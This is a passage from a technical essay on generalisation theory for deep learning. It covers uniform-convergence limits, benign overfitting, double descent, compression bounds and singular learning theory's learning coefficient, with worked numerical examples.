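| 0.1 | 101.1π | 1.1π | negative | 0 |
| 0.01 | 10.11π | 0.11π | positive | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1.011π | 1.011π | negative | 0 |

Each point's label sets one decimal digit of α/π, to 1 if the label is 0 and to 0 if the label is 1. The last digit is always 1, which keeps the sine from being exactly zero. With 50,001 digits, the same method can fit any labels on 50,000 points of this kind. A single real number can hold an unlimited amount of information, which a parameter count doesn't measure. Applied mechanically to this family, BIC would give a penalty of only 5.4 nats for 50,000 examples.

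A model can also have many parameters and a low VC dimension. A classifier that outputs 1 whenever x is greater than θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ₁₀₀₀ has 1,000 parameters, but its VC dimension is 1 because the parameters together set only one threshold.

### Restricting the class to what training finds

Uniform convergence might still give a useful guarantee if we leave out functions that training never finds. The random-label experiment shows that this doesn't help if the guarantee must cover all data, but one could restrict the class to functions that training finds on real labels. Many researchers tried to do this by limiting the size of the weights, or how far training moves them from their starting values.

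Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested such bounds on MNIST, using fully connected networks with five layers and 1,024 units per layer. They updated the weights after every image and stopped when the network classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43) with the number m of training images. Two leading bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, because the weights moved further when there were more training images. At those rates, 16 times as much data would cut the test error to less than a third while making the bound more than six times larger. The bounds scaled better with m when the batches were larger, so the exact rates depend on the training procedure.

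They then constructed a problem in which no choice of class helps. Each input combines a short signal, which determines the label, with pure noise that has far more dimensions than there are training examples. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one training step, which adds up all the inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. The resulting weights contain the signal, but also the noise from every training example.

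With their choice of scales, the signal in a new input contributes 4 towards the correct label, and the stored noise contributes almost nothing because the new noise is nearly at right angles to it. On a training input, the signal again contributes 4, and the input's own stored noise adds about 32. If one reverses the noise in that training input but keeps its signal and label, the noise contributes about −32 and the total is about −28. The classifier therefore gets almost every new input right, but misclassifies every training input altered in this way.

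Because the noise is symmetric, the altered training set is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a small fraction of training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every function. Each training set has its own altered version, so excluding up to a quarter of all training sets still leaves some complete pairs. In such a pair, the function learned from one set has a true error near zero but an error of 100% on the other set. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that a uniform bound must therefore be close to 1, even if the class contains only functions that this algorithm finds and whose true error is tiny.

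A network with 100,000 hidden units, trained in the ordinary way, behaved similarly. It learned to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. When they moved every training point onto the other sphere and switched its label, the network got all of these points wrong, although its error on new points was small. They think the boundary learned in training is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training points, and they conjecture that this is true of deep networks in general. Their proofs cover only specially constructed problems, so *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) overstates the result when it describes it as a proof that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning.

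### Replies and further limits

Nagarajan and Kolter note that their result applies only to two-sided bounds, which control the gap between training and true error in both directions. A one-sided bound limits only how far the true error exceeds the training error, so it must be small if every function in the class has a tiny true error. Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, extended the negative result to one-sided bounds by requiring the class to work for a whole family of problems, on the grounds that the true distribution isn't known when the bound is chosen. They also proved good generalisation without uniform convergence, both in the linear problem and for a two-layer network, for classifiers that separate the training classes by nearly the widest possible margin. A classifier with half the widest margin can fail completely.

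Negrea and colleagues defended uniform convergence by applying it to a substitute for the learned function. In linear regression, for example, the substitute is the function the learner would have found if the training labels had contained no noise. The substitute belongs to a class that has uniform convergence, and one can calculate separately how much its error differs from the learned function's. In a problem modelled on the one with the reversed noise, discarding a few bits of information about the learned function was enough to make the method work.

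Another reply is to keep the learned function but compare it only with others that fit the same training data perfectly. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) does this for linear regression with bell-shaped (Gaussian) data. It shows that if an interpolating function's weights have a length of at most B, its true error is at most about B² times the average squared length of an input, divided by n. Under suitable conditions, the bound for the shortest interpolating weights approaches the noise level as the data grow. So uniform convergence can explain why interpolation is harmless even with noisy labels, as long as one uses it to bound the true error of interpolating functions rather than to show that the gap between training and true error disappears.

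These replies show that the failure is not universal, but they do not give a useful bound for an ordinary image classifier. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) observes that they need either a substitute predictor or a restricted setting. Leroux and colleagues survey another approach, which considers only the parameter settings that one training run passes through. Its bounds need an extra term for how strongly this set depends on the data. That term is intractable for practical training methods, so the most recent work assumes stability instead, which means roughly that changing a few training examples has little effect on the result.

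*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general obstacle, which applies to any formula that estimates the true error from the training data, the learned function and the model class. If the number of examples is at most half the VC dimension, every such formula is off by at least about an eighth for at least 49% of the combinations of learning algorithm and data distribution. The paper recommends looking for bounds specific to an algorithm and a distribution. A test set avoids the problem but, as the paper points out, it measures how well a function predicts without explaining why.

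Some bounds for large models do guarantee better performance than guessing. They depend on how likely the learned function was before training, or on how far it can be compressed, rather than on how many functions the model can compute. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) gives bounds on the generalisation gap for language models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and these bounds shrink as the models grow. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports bounds that improve with model size even with the data fixed at 2 billion tokens. Such results usually come with restrictions. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that many earlier bounds apply only to networks with random weights, and that those for language models require compression and assume a finite set of possible models. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that compression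 bounds are tight only when functions that compress well also fit the data, which is an assumption about the data as much as about the network.

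## How a model that can fit anything can still generalise

The classical arguments consider every function a learner could fit, but how well it predicts depends on which of the functions that fit the data it picks. Two bodies of mathematics explain how it can pick a good one. One concerns learners that choose the exact fit with the smallest weights. The other assigns each function a probability in advance and bounds the learner's error with a penalty that depends only on the function it picks, not on the others it could have picked. Neither depends on any property of neural networks.

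### The smallest exact fit

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. Fitting n examples exactly with d features means solving n equations, Xw = y, where each row of X holds one example's features, w holds the d weights and y holds the targets. If d is larger than n, there are usually infinitely many solutions.

A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ can fit a single example with features (2, 1) and target 5 in many ways. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 work, including (2.5, 0), (0, 5) and (3, −1). Because the gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input (2, 1), gradient descent can move the weights only along that direction. If it starts from zero, it stops at the weights (2, 1), which are the solution closest to zero. If it starts from (1, −2), which is at right angles to the input, it ends at (3, −1) instead.

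With n examples, every step adds some combination of the n inputs, and only one exact fit has that form:

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

When gradient descent trains a linear model from zero weights, it finds the exact fit with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. It does so without an added penalty for large weights. Zhang and colleagues pointed out this preference in their paper on random labels.

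### Where the noise goes

A model that fits noisy targets exactly has to store the noise somewhere in its weights. Suppose there are 100 training examples, and the target is the sum of one useful feature and noise, each with variance 1. Another 10,000 features, each with variance 0.001, are unrelated to the target and to one another. All these variables are normally distributed.

In the irrelevant features, the product of a training input with itself is about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. Its product with any other input is only about 0.1 in size, because positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Each example therefore has a direction almost to itself, which the learner can use to correct its prediction for that example alone. A correction of size r adds about r²/10 to the squared norm. If u is the weight on the useful feature, the smallest exact fit roughly minimises

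u² + Σ (yᵢ − uxᵢ)² / 10

The solution is u ≈ 100/110 = 0.91, close to the true value of 1. The other weights fit the part of each training target that the useful feature doesn't explain.

On a new input, each stored correction contributes only about a hundredth of its size, with a random sign. The 100 corrections together add about 100 × (1/100)² = 0.01 to the squared error. The shrinkage of u from 1 to 0.91 adds another 0.008, and so does the random error in estimating u. The best possible predictor has an error of 1 because of the noise, and the learned predictor has an error of about 1.03, although its training error is zero.

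In a 2021 paper quoted by Sterkenburg and colleagues, Bartlett and others call this a "simple-plus-spiky decomposition". The model predicts with the simple part, which here is the useful feature. The spiky part is large at the training inputs and close to zero elsewhere. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier also had a spiky part, which ruined its predictions on the reversed training inputs but hardly affected those on new inputs.

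### When overfitting is harmless

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the smallest exact fit predicts almost as well as possible. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, scaled so that λ₁ = 1. The condition uses two measures of how many directions effectively remain after the first k:

rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

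Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If the remaining variances are all equal, both measures simply count the remaining directions. Let k\* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where b is a constant. Up to constant factors, noise of variance σ² then adds σ²(k\*/n + n/Rₖ\*) to the error. Overfitting is benign if three ratios all go to zero as n grows:

r₀/n → 0,  k\*/n → 0,  n/Rₖ\* → 0

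In words, the total variance must be small compared with the number of examples, or the fit loses the signal. Only a few directions may have large variance, and there must be far more small directions than examples, so that the noise can spread across them. In the example above, r₀ = 11, k\* = 1 and R₁ = 10,000, so the ratios are 0.11, 0.01 and 0.01. Koehler and colleagues express the requirement on the noise more simply. The variation in the inputs must split into a part with few directions compared with n and a remainder with a large effective dimension.

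This is hard to satisfy with infinitely many features whose variances are fixed. If λₖ falls roughly as a power of k, it must fall as 1/k, with an extra logarithmic factor that keeps the sum finite. The condition is much easier to satisfy with a finite but growing number of features. The main variances can then even fall exponentially, as long as every direction also has a little extra variance, there are many more directions than examples, and the total extra variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

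Bartlett and colleagues therefore conclude that benign overfitting in this setting requires far more parameters than examples. Their theorem also assumes that the features' components along the principal directions are independent. They note that this assumption fails even for very wide neural networks that behave almost like linear models, so the result doesn't directly apply to these networks.

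### Double descent

The same example shows what happens as a model grows. The table gives the average excess error (the squared error above the unavoidable 1) for different numbers of irrelevant features. The learner uses ordinary least squares with up to 98 irrelevant features and the smallest exact fit with 100 or more.

| Irrelevant features | Total weights | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
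| 20 | 21 | 0.27 |
| 90 | 91 | 11.4 |
| 110 | 111 | 10.0 |
| 200 | 201 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 0.83 |

With 99 irrelevant features, there are as many weights as examples and only one exact fit. Its weights can be very large, and its average error is infinite. More features allow other exact fits with smaller weights, and the error falls again. A million irrelevant features have a total variance of 1,000, ten times the number of examples. Fitting the targets with them then takes such small weights that the weight on the useful feature shrinks to 0.09 and the signal is nearly lost. Someone who knew which feature was useful would do best to leave out all the others.

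In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and his co-authors drew attention to this pattern and named it double descent. As they enlarged a model, the test error fell, rose to a peak near the size at which the model could first fit every training example, and then fell again. They found it in small neural networks, decision trees, boosting (which adds up many small trees) and linear regression on random features. Andrea Montanari, a statistician at Stanford, told Communications of the ACM that this generality was Belkin's most important discovery. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* traces the effect itself back at least to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989.

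Polynomials can show double descent too, even though those of high degree are known for swinging wildly between data points. Suppose the true function is a straight line and there are 20 training points, again with noise of variance 1. We write the fitted polynomial as a weighted sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard set with one polynomial for each degree and values between −1 and 1. We place the training points at the zeros of the degree-20 Chebyshev polynomial. Among the exact fits, we choose the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, counting the squares for terms above degree 1 a thousand times as heavily.

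For new inputs spread out like the training points, the excess error is then 0.10 at degree 1, 1.00 at degree 19 and 0.19 at degree 199. At degree 19, only one polynomial fits the data exactly. At degree 199, ten building blocks, including those of degree 3, 37, 43 and 77, take the same values at every training point, apart from the sign. The learner splits what would be one block's coefficient evenly across all ten, so their contributions add up at the training points and mostly cancel elsewhere. The extra penalty on high degrees is needed to stop the learner from spreading out most of the straight line in the same way. A polynomial's behaviour at high degree therefore depends on how the learner chooses among the exact fits.

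### Is the classical curve really broken?

Double descent seems to contradict the textbook picture, in which error falls and then rises as a model becomes more complex. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that in several cases the contradiction comes from what people plot on the horizontal axis. They repeated Belkin's experiments on trees, boosting and linear regression, using 10,000 MNIST images, and found that each experiment increases the number of parameters in two ways.

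With trees, for example, Curth and colleagues first add leaves to a single tree. Once it can't grow any further, they add more trees and average their predictions. Adding leaves produces the familiar U- or L-shaped error curve, while adding trees only reduces the error. The second descent begins at the switch from leaves to trees, and by switching earlier, they could move the peak or remove it.

A similar switch happens in linear regression, but it is less visible. Curth and colleagues prove that the smallest exact fit is the same as an ordinary regression on n new features, computed from the inputs alone. Beyond d = n, additional features improve those n features but don't increase their number. Curth and colleagues could even produce several peaks by alternating between the two ways of adding parameters.

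They also propose a better measure of complexity. All these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training targets. If s(x) is the list of weights for a new input x, the effective number of parameters is n times the average of ‖s(x)‖² over new inputs. For example, a method that averages the k nearest training targets has n/k effective parameters. When they plotted test error against this number, the double-descent curves took the classical U shape.

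In linear regression, part of this agreement is true by definition. Noise of variance σ² adds σ²‖s(x)‖² to the expected squared error at x, so the damage from noise has to grow with the effective number of parameters. In the example with irrelevant features, the smallest exact fit has about 100 effective parameters with 200 irrelevant features, and fewer than two with 10,000. The measure describes well why the larger model is safer, but one can calculate it only after deciding how the learner chooses a fit. Curth and colleagues studied only methods other than deep learning and left open whether the same analysis works for deep networks.

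*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* explains double descent in both networks and linear models with a rival measure, which counts the directions in parameter space in which the loss curves sharply. Curth and colleagues reject this measure too, because in linear regression it does not decrease once there are more parameters than examples. The algebra supports them, since adding a feature can only increase the curvatures that the measure counts, unless one also rescales the features.

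### A price for each function

The analysis of smallest exact fits needs detailed assumptions about the inputs. Another argument needs only independent examples from one source. For a single function chosen before anyone sees the data, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most exp(−2nt²) that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t. Now give every function h a weight P(h) in advance, with weights that add up to at most 1, and allow each function a failure probability of δP(h). Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to δP(h) gives

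t = √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for all the functions at once, including whichever one the learner picks. The list can contain every function that has a finite description. The bound is looser if the chosen function has a low weight, but it doesn't depend on how many other functions are on the list.

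One way to set the weights is to fix a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and to give a function with a codeword of C bits the weight 2⁻ᶜ. The weights then add up to at most 1, and the bound becomes

generalisation gap ≤ √( (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

For 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Description of the function | Code length C in bits | Bound on the gap |
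|---|---|---|
| Strongly compressed network | 8,000 | 0.24 |
| Less compressed network | 40,000 | 0.53 |
| List of random labels for the training images | about 166,000 | 1.07 |
| 500,000 parameters at 32 bits each | 16,000,000 | 10.5 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the last two rows guarantee nothing. Reaching the first row would require describing the whole digit network with one bit for every 62 parameters. An ordinary compressed file may not satisfy the rule about codewords, but marking where it ends adds only a couple of dozen bits at this size.

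The third row applies the bound to the random-label experiment. A network that fits 50,000 random labels must encode them in some form, and no code fixed in advance can describe such labels in much less than 166,000 bits on average. So although the VC dimension is the same for random and real labels, the bound gives no guarantee for random labels but can give a useful one for real labels if the learned function has a short description.

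There is some disagreement about how much this explains. Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* says that a function which fits the data and compresses well will provably generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues say they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to generalisation in the way that classical theory does for classes of functions. Wilson is right about the theorem, but it holds for any code, however strange. Each of the 1,000 random lookup tables from the previous section could have a ten-bit codeword, which would guarantee it the same small gap as before. The guarantee comes from the scarcity of short codewords. A low error still depends on whether real data are compressible in the chosen code.

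### Bounds for real networks

To calculate such a bound, one trains a network, measures its training error, compresses the network and puts the file size into the formula. The bound holds for any training method, even one that makes no use of the weights P(h). If those weights suit the learned function badly, the bound still holds but is loose.

PAC-Bayes bounds ("probably approximately correct" learning combined with a Bayesian prior) reduce the complexity penalty further. They apply to a network with parameters drawn at random from a distribution Q, and they replace ln(1/P(h)) with the divergence of Q from a prior P fixed in advance. If a parameter can lie anywhere in an eighth of its prior range without harming the predictions, it adds about three bits to the divergence, however many digits the computer stores. Dziugaite and Roy used this method to get a meaningful guarantee for networks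 trained on real MNIST labels. Their bound was vacuous for random labels, as it should be.

Later bounds are much tighter. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that guarantees, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give 90%. The true error may be much lower than the bound, since the theorem has to hold for every function on the list.

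Language models need a modified theorem, because their loss has no upper limit and the tokens in a text depend on one another. Researchers have used the modified theorem to obtain guarantees better than guessing for models with billions of parameters. Wilson uses compression to explain why some of the bounds in the previous section get tighter as models grow. He reports that larger trained networks can take up less total storage than smaller ones, but calls the reason an open question.

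### Measuring compression during training

Compressing a finished network is hard, and a poor compression method gives a poor bound. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, try to measure the description length from the training process instead. A hypothetical sender transmits the training labels, in blocks, to a receiver who already has the images and the training procedure. Both train a network on the blocks sent so far and use its predictions to encode and decode the next block, so a label takes few bits if the network gave it a high probability.

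The sum of these code lengths is the total code length, which resembles −log Z from the previous section. Yang and colleagues subtract the labels' code length under the final network and call the difference the regret. Since the receiver can reproduce the final network at the end, the extra bits seem to describe that network.

Yang and colleagues prove a version of this idea, in which the average regret is at least the average description length of the trained parameters, using a code suited to the range of networks the algorithm tends to produce. The proof assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as much probability as one could by inferring them from its parameters. This assumption can fail if the network underfits, or if it memorises so strongly that its parameters reveal the labels. The researchers say that nobody can check it directly for deep networks.

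They then derive a guarantee for the test error, but it is too weak to exclude any outcome. It applies to a fixed collection of examples split at random into training and test sets, and rules out outcomes that would be too improbable under such a split. In the worst outcome, the model gets every training example right and every test example wrong. A random split puts all the errors into the test set with probability 1/N, where N is the number of possible splits. But the theorem rules out only outcomes with a probability below δ/(2N), and the regret lowers that threshold further, so it can never rule out total failure on the test set. The guarantee for randomised training has the same problem when the training error is zero, because it also includes the description length of the split.

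In experiments on 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, both in loss and in classification error. An estimate of how much information the parameters hold about the training data had correlations of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in classification error. The regret was also closely related to the gap on CIFAR-100, except for three networks that had barely learned their training data.

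A high correlation is less surprising than it looks, because most of the regret comes from the loss on blocks the network hasn't yet trained on, minus the final training loss. This difference is already close to a generalisation gap, averaged over smaller training sets. The regret may be a practical way to compare networks without a separate test set, but the correlation is weak evidence that compression makes them generalise.

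### What remains peculiar to neural networks

Wilson argues that none of these effects is special to deep learning or very mysterious, and that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". His central idea is a soft inductive bias. A learner can keep complicated functions available, rather than excluding them, and prefer simpler ones when they fit equally well.

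Wilson's main example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the degree, such as Σ γʲwⱼ² with γ greater than 1. It fits pure noise exactly, yet it gives sensible curves when the data have a pattern. He also compared polynomials of degree 2 and 15 with a penalised one of degree 15 on three problems of varying complexity. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others for every amount of data. Wilson criticises a well-known textbook example in which the Bayesian evidence is highest for a polynomial of intermediate degree. He attributes that result to a prior that treats all coefficients alike, and says that with a prior favouring low degrees, the evidence could have been highest for an arbitrarily high degree.

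These examples answer the first question well, since they show several ways in which a model that can fit anything may still generalise. They don't explain why neural networks do so much better than polynomials on photographs, and Wilson doesn't claim that they do. He notes that performance alone sets neural networks apart, and that their wide lead over other methods in the 2012 ImageNet competition revived interest in them.

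Wilson considers representation learning the most distinctive feature of neural networks. Many older models have the form f(x) = w·φ(x), where someone fixes the features φ in advance and the learner sets only the weights w. A network has the form f(x) = w·φ(x, v) and also learns the features' parameters v. In effect, it learns which inputs to treat as similar. Two photographs of faces turned to the same angle may differ in almost every pixel, but a network trained to predict the angle can represent them in nearly the same way. Wilson says such a network can predict a 60-degree rotation accurately after seeing only quite different angles. Other methods can learn features too, but networks are relatively efficient at it when inputs have many dimensions, and he says it isn't entirely clear why.

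Wilson names two more distinctive properties. One is that the same kind of network works well on many sorts of data, so transformers have replaced specialised models for images and text. The other is mode connectivity, which means that separate training runs often end at different parameter settings connected by a path along which the loss stays low.

Researchers disagree about how much of the advantage comes from learned features. Communications of the ACM quotes Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, who thinks that any explanation of deep learning has to go beyond kernel machines, which compare inputs by a fixed measure of similarity. Montanari says it is easy to construct problems where networks work well and no kernel method does. Belkin replies that proofs of what networks can compute don't show that real networks compute it, and he hopes that kernels will turn out to learn features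 too. Arthur Jacot, who helped develop the theory of very wide networks, points out that some useful features come from the architecture rather than training. Kernel methods improve enormously on images when researchers build the features of convolutional networks into them.

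## Singular learning theory and the effective number of parameters

Singular learning theory repeats the calculation behind BIC without assuming that the loss curves upwards in every direction around a single lowest point. The learning coefficient λ then replaces half the parameter count. Murfet considers this answer to the first question nearly complete.

### Singular models

A statistical model is regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and every small change to a setting changes the predictions at a non-zero rate. Any other model is singular. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) puts this in terms of the average loss on new data, calling a model singular if several settings minimise that loss or if the loss has no curvature in some direction at a minimum.

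The rescaling symmetry of the hidden units is enough to make the digit network singular. But Murfet told Daniel Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that such symmetries are boring, because they exist almost everywhere in parameter space. The theory matters because some parameter settings have many more flat directions than others, and a Bayesian learner favours the settings with more.

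Two parameters are enough to show this. Suppose a model predicts a number y from an input x as abx plus normal noise, which makes it a linear network with one hidden unit. Suppose also that the true function is zero, so y is pure noise. With a suitable scale for x and the noise, the excess loss, meaning the loss above the lowest possible value, is

K(a, b) = a²b²

Every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect. These settings form two lines that cross at the origin, a shape that no bell curve has. Starting from the origin, one can change either a or b and stay on these lines, but not both at once.

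### Measuring volume instead of counting parameters

Singular learning theory measures how much of the parameter space is nearly perfect. Let V(t) be the share of the prior on settings with an excess loss of at most t. For small t,

V(t) ≈ c t^λ (log 1/t)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient (also called the real log canonical threshold) and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A smaller λ means that more of the space is nearly perfect. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, state the theorem behind this formula. It covers every loss that is analytic, which means that a power series describes it exactly around each point, and it makes λ a rational number.

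In a regular model with d parameters, the nearly perfect settings fill an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √t. Its volume is proportional to t^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. If a model has ten parameters and its loss is the sum of the squares of only eight of them, λ is 4 rather than 5.

For the loss a²b², suppose the prior is uniform, with a and b between −1 and 1. The excess loss is at most t when |ab| is at most √t, and the share of the square where this holds is exactly

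V(t) = √t (1 + ½ log(1/t))

So λ = ½ and m = 2. For t = 1/10,000, the nearly perfect settings take up 5.6% of the square. With the regular loss a² + b², they would take up 0.008%, about 1/700 as much.

When the loss is a product of powers of the parameters, a parameter raised to the power k contributes 1/k, λ is the smallest contribution, and m is the number of parameters that make it. For example, a²b² has λ = ½ and m = 2, while a²b⁴ has λ = ¼ and m = 1. A 1964 theorem of Heisuke Hironaka extends this rule to other analytic losses, because some change of coordinates always makes the loss locally a product of powers, up to a factor that is never zero. The change of coordinates also stretches volumes, so the integral that Lin discusses in *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning* contains two products of powers, one for the loss and one for the stretching. A parameter raised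 to the power k in the loss and h in the stretching factor contributes (h + 1)/k. For instance, putting b = av turns a² + b² into a²(1 + v²) and stretches areas by |a|, so a contributes (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the correct λ for a regular model with two parameters.

### The free energy formula

A setting with excess loss K contributes to the evidence Z in proportion to exp(−nK), which is close to 1 if K is much smaller than 1/n and close to 0 if K is much larger. So Z is roughly exp(−nL) times V(1/n), where L is the training loss at the best setting. Taking logarithms gives Watanabe's formula for −log Z, which physicists call the free energy:

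−log Z ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

The terms it leaves out stay bounded as n grows. With λ = d/2 and m = 1, the formula is BIC.

For the a²b² model with n = 10,000, log n is 9.2 and log log n is 2.2, so the penalty is ½ × 9.2 − 2.2 = 2.4 nats, compared with 9.2 under BIC. Averaging exp(−na²b²) over the square directly gives a penalty of 3.0 nats. The formula's result is a little low because it leaves out the constant term, but it is far closer than BIC's.

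The formula also describes a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Suppose the best settings have λ = 5, and another region has λ = 4 but its loss is 0.01 nats per example higher. Ignoring the smaller terms, the less accurate region has the lower free energy while 0.01n is less than log n, which holds up to about n = 650. After that, the posterior moves to the best settings. Carroll's post, *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, makes the same point in general: with enough data, the posterior concentrates on the most accurate settings and, among equally accurate ones, on those with the lowest λ. With less data, it can concentrate on simpler settings that are slightly less accurate.

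The effect on the digit network is harder to determine. If 100 of its 630 hidden units are enough to compute the true function, switching off the other 530 leaves at most 84,800 constrained parameters, so λ is at most 42,400, compared with 250,000 under BIC. That reduces the penalty from 2.7 million nats to at most 460,000, which is still up to four times what a perfect fit would gain over guessing. To beat guessing on 50,000 images, the network would need a λ below about 10,600. The true λ may be lower than this upper limit of 42,400, but the calculation shows that a singular network also needs a small learning coefficient to beat guessing.

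### From free energy to prediction error

Since −log Z is the total log loss of a Bayesian learner that predicts each label before seeing it, the formula also gives the error on the next example. Going from n to n + 1 examples adds λ log(n + 1) − λ log n to the penalty, which is about λ/n. Watanabe proved that the expected Bayes generalisation error is indeed

lowest possible loss + λ/n

for large n. For the a²b² model with 10,000 examples, the excess is 0.00005 nats, half the value for a regular model with two parameters.

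Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, compared this result to the VC dimension in a comment on Skalse's essay. Unlike the VC dimension, the learning coefficient describes the average case, and it depends on the true distribution of the data, the prior and the map from parameters to predictions. The theory can therefore predict a low error for a network on one kind of data and a high error for the same network on another, which a capacity bound cannot do.

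### Known values for networks

The exact value of λ is hard to calculate, and mathematicians know it for only a few kinds of network. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found it for a network with one input, one output and H hidden units that apply the S-shaped function tanh, without offsets, when the true function is zero. If i is the largest whole number with i² ≤ H, then

λ = (H + i² + i) / (4i + 2)

With one hidden unit, this gives λ = ½, as in the a²b² model. With 100 hidden units, the network has 200 parameters and λ = 5, whereas BIC would use 100 in place of λ. For large H, λ is close to ½√H, so quadrupling the number of hidden units only doubles λ.

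For shallow networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, only bounds on λ are known. Aoyagi also found λ for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in succession. Murfet highlights her result that λ stays below a fixed limit no matter how many layers are added. In the simplest case, with one unit per layer, the loss is a²b²c²… and λ = ½ at any depth.

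The value of λ can also differ between settings that compute the same function. The local learning coefficient applies the definition to a small region around one setting, and the overall λ is the lowest local value among the best settings. Muta and Imaizumi give an example with three linear layers, which take five inputs to three units, then to two, then to one output. The true function is again zero, which the network can reproduce by setting all the weights in any one layer to zero. With the other two layers at simple non-zero values, their formulas give a local λ of 1 if the last layer is zero, 1.5 if the middle layer is zero and 2.5 if the first layer is zero, compared with 11.5 for half the parameter count.

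Muta and Imaizumi also prove that 2λ is at least as large as the number of directions in which the loss has positive curvature at a minimum. It can be larger, because λ also reflects slower increases in the loss. At the origin of the a²b² model, for example, the loss has no curvature in any direction, but 2λ = 1.

### Estimating λ in trained networks

For other networks, researchers estimate the local learning coefficient numerically. They start from the trained parameters w\* and let them wander at random nearby, with a force that pulls them towards lower loss and another that pulls them back towards w\*. Then they calculate

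λ̂ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at w\*)

where β controls how strongly the loss restricts the wandering. If the loss near w\* is a sum of k squares and the pull towards w\* is weak, the average rise is k/(2nβ), so the estimate is k/2, as it should be. The usual procedure takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise to each step.

Murfet told Filan that he was at first extremely pessimistic about estimating λ in large models, because nobody can sample their posterior accurately. But Zach Furman and Edmund Lau tested the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the true λ, and the estimates were fairly accurate. Murfet warned that these networks are less degenerate than ordinary ones. Nobody knows the true λ of a language model, and he trusts changes in the estimate during training more than its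 absolute value.

Urdshals and colleagues used compression as an independent check. They prove that if some setting of a model's parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly, there is a code that describes a model and the data with only λ log n − (m − 1) log log n more nats than the best possible code, up to a constant. The code gives short descriptions to functions that occupy a large volume of parameter space, because their parameters need less precision. By a less formal argument, a model with a higher λ should also need more bits per parameter to keep its loss within a fixed tolerance.

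They tested this on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They rounded every weight to a grid of evenly spaced values and found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Copies with a higher estimated λ needed finer grids, and over a large part of training the number of grid intervals needed rose almost linearly with the estimate (R² = 0.98).

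This is encouraging, but weaker evidence for the theory than the close fit suggests. The researchers left some saved copies out of the fitted lines. Both quantities also rose during training, so they might be correlated even if neither determined the other. The theory also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of intervals, rather than for the number of intervals itself, although the two relationships are hard to tell apart over a narrow range. The experiment also shows that a lower λ isn't always better, since λ rose while the models were learning to predict text.

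### The limit of infinite data

Like BIC, Watanabe's formulas hold for a fixed model as n goes to infinity, and they can be inaccurate at finite n even for small models. If the loss is K = a²b²c²d², then λ = ½ and m = 4, and for n = 10,000 the formula gives a penalty of −2.1 nats. The penalty can't be negative, because it is minus the log of the average of exp(−nK), and that average can't exceed 1. Computing the average with each of the four parameters uniform between −1 and 1 gives a penalty of 1.2 nats. Watanabe's formula is much closer to this than BIC, which gives 18.4 nats, but the constant it leaves out is larger than the penalty itself.

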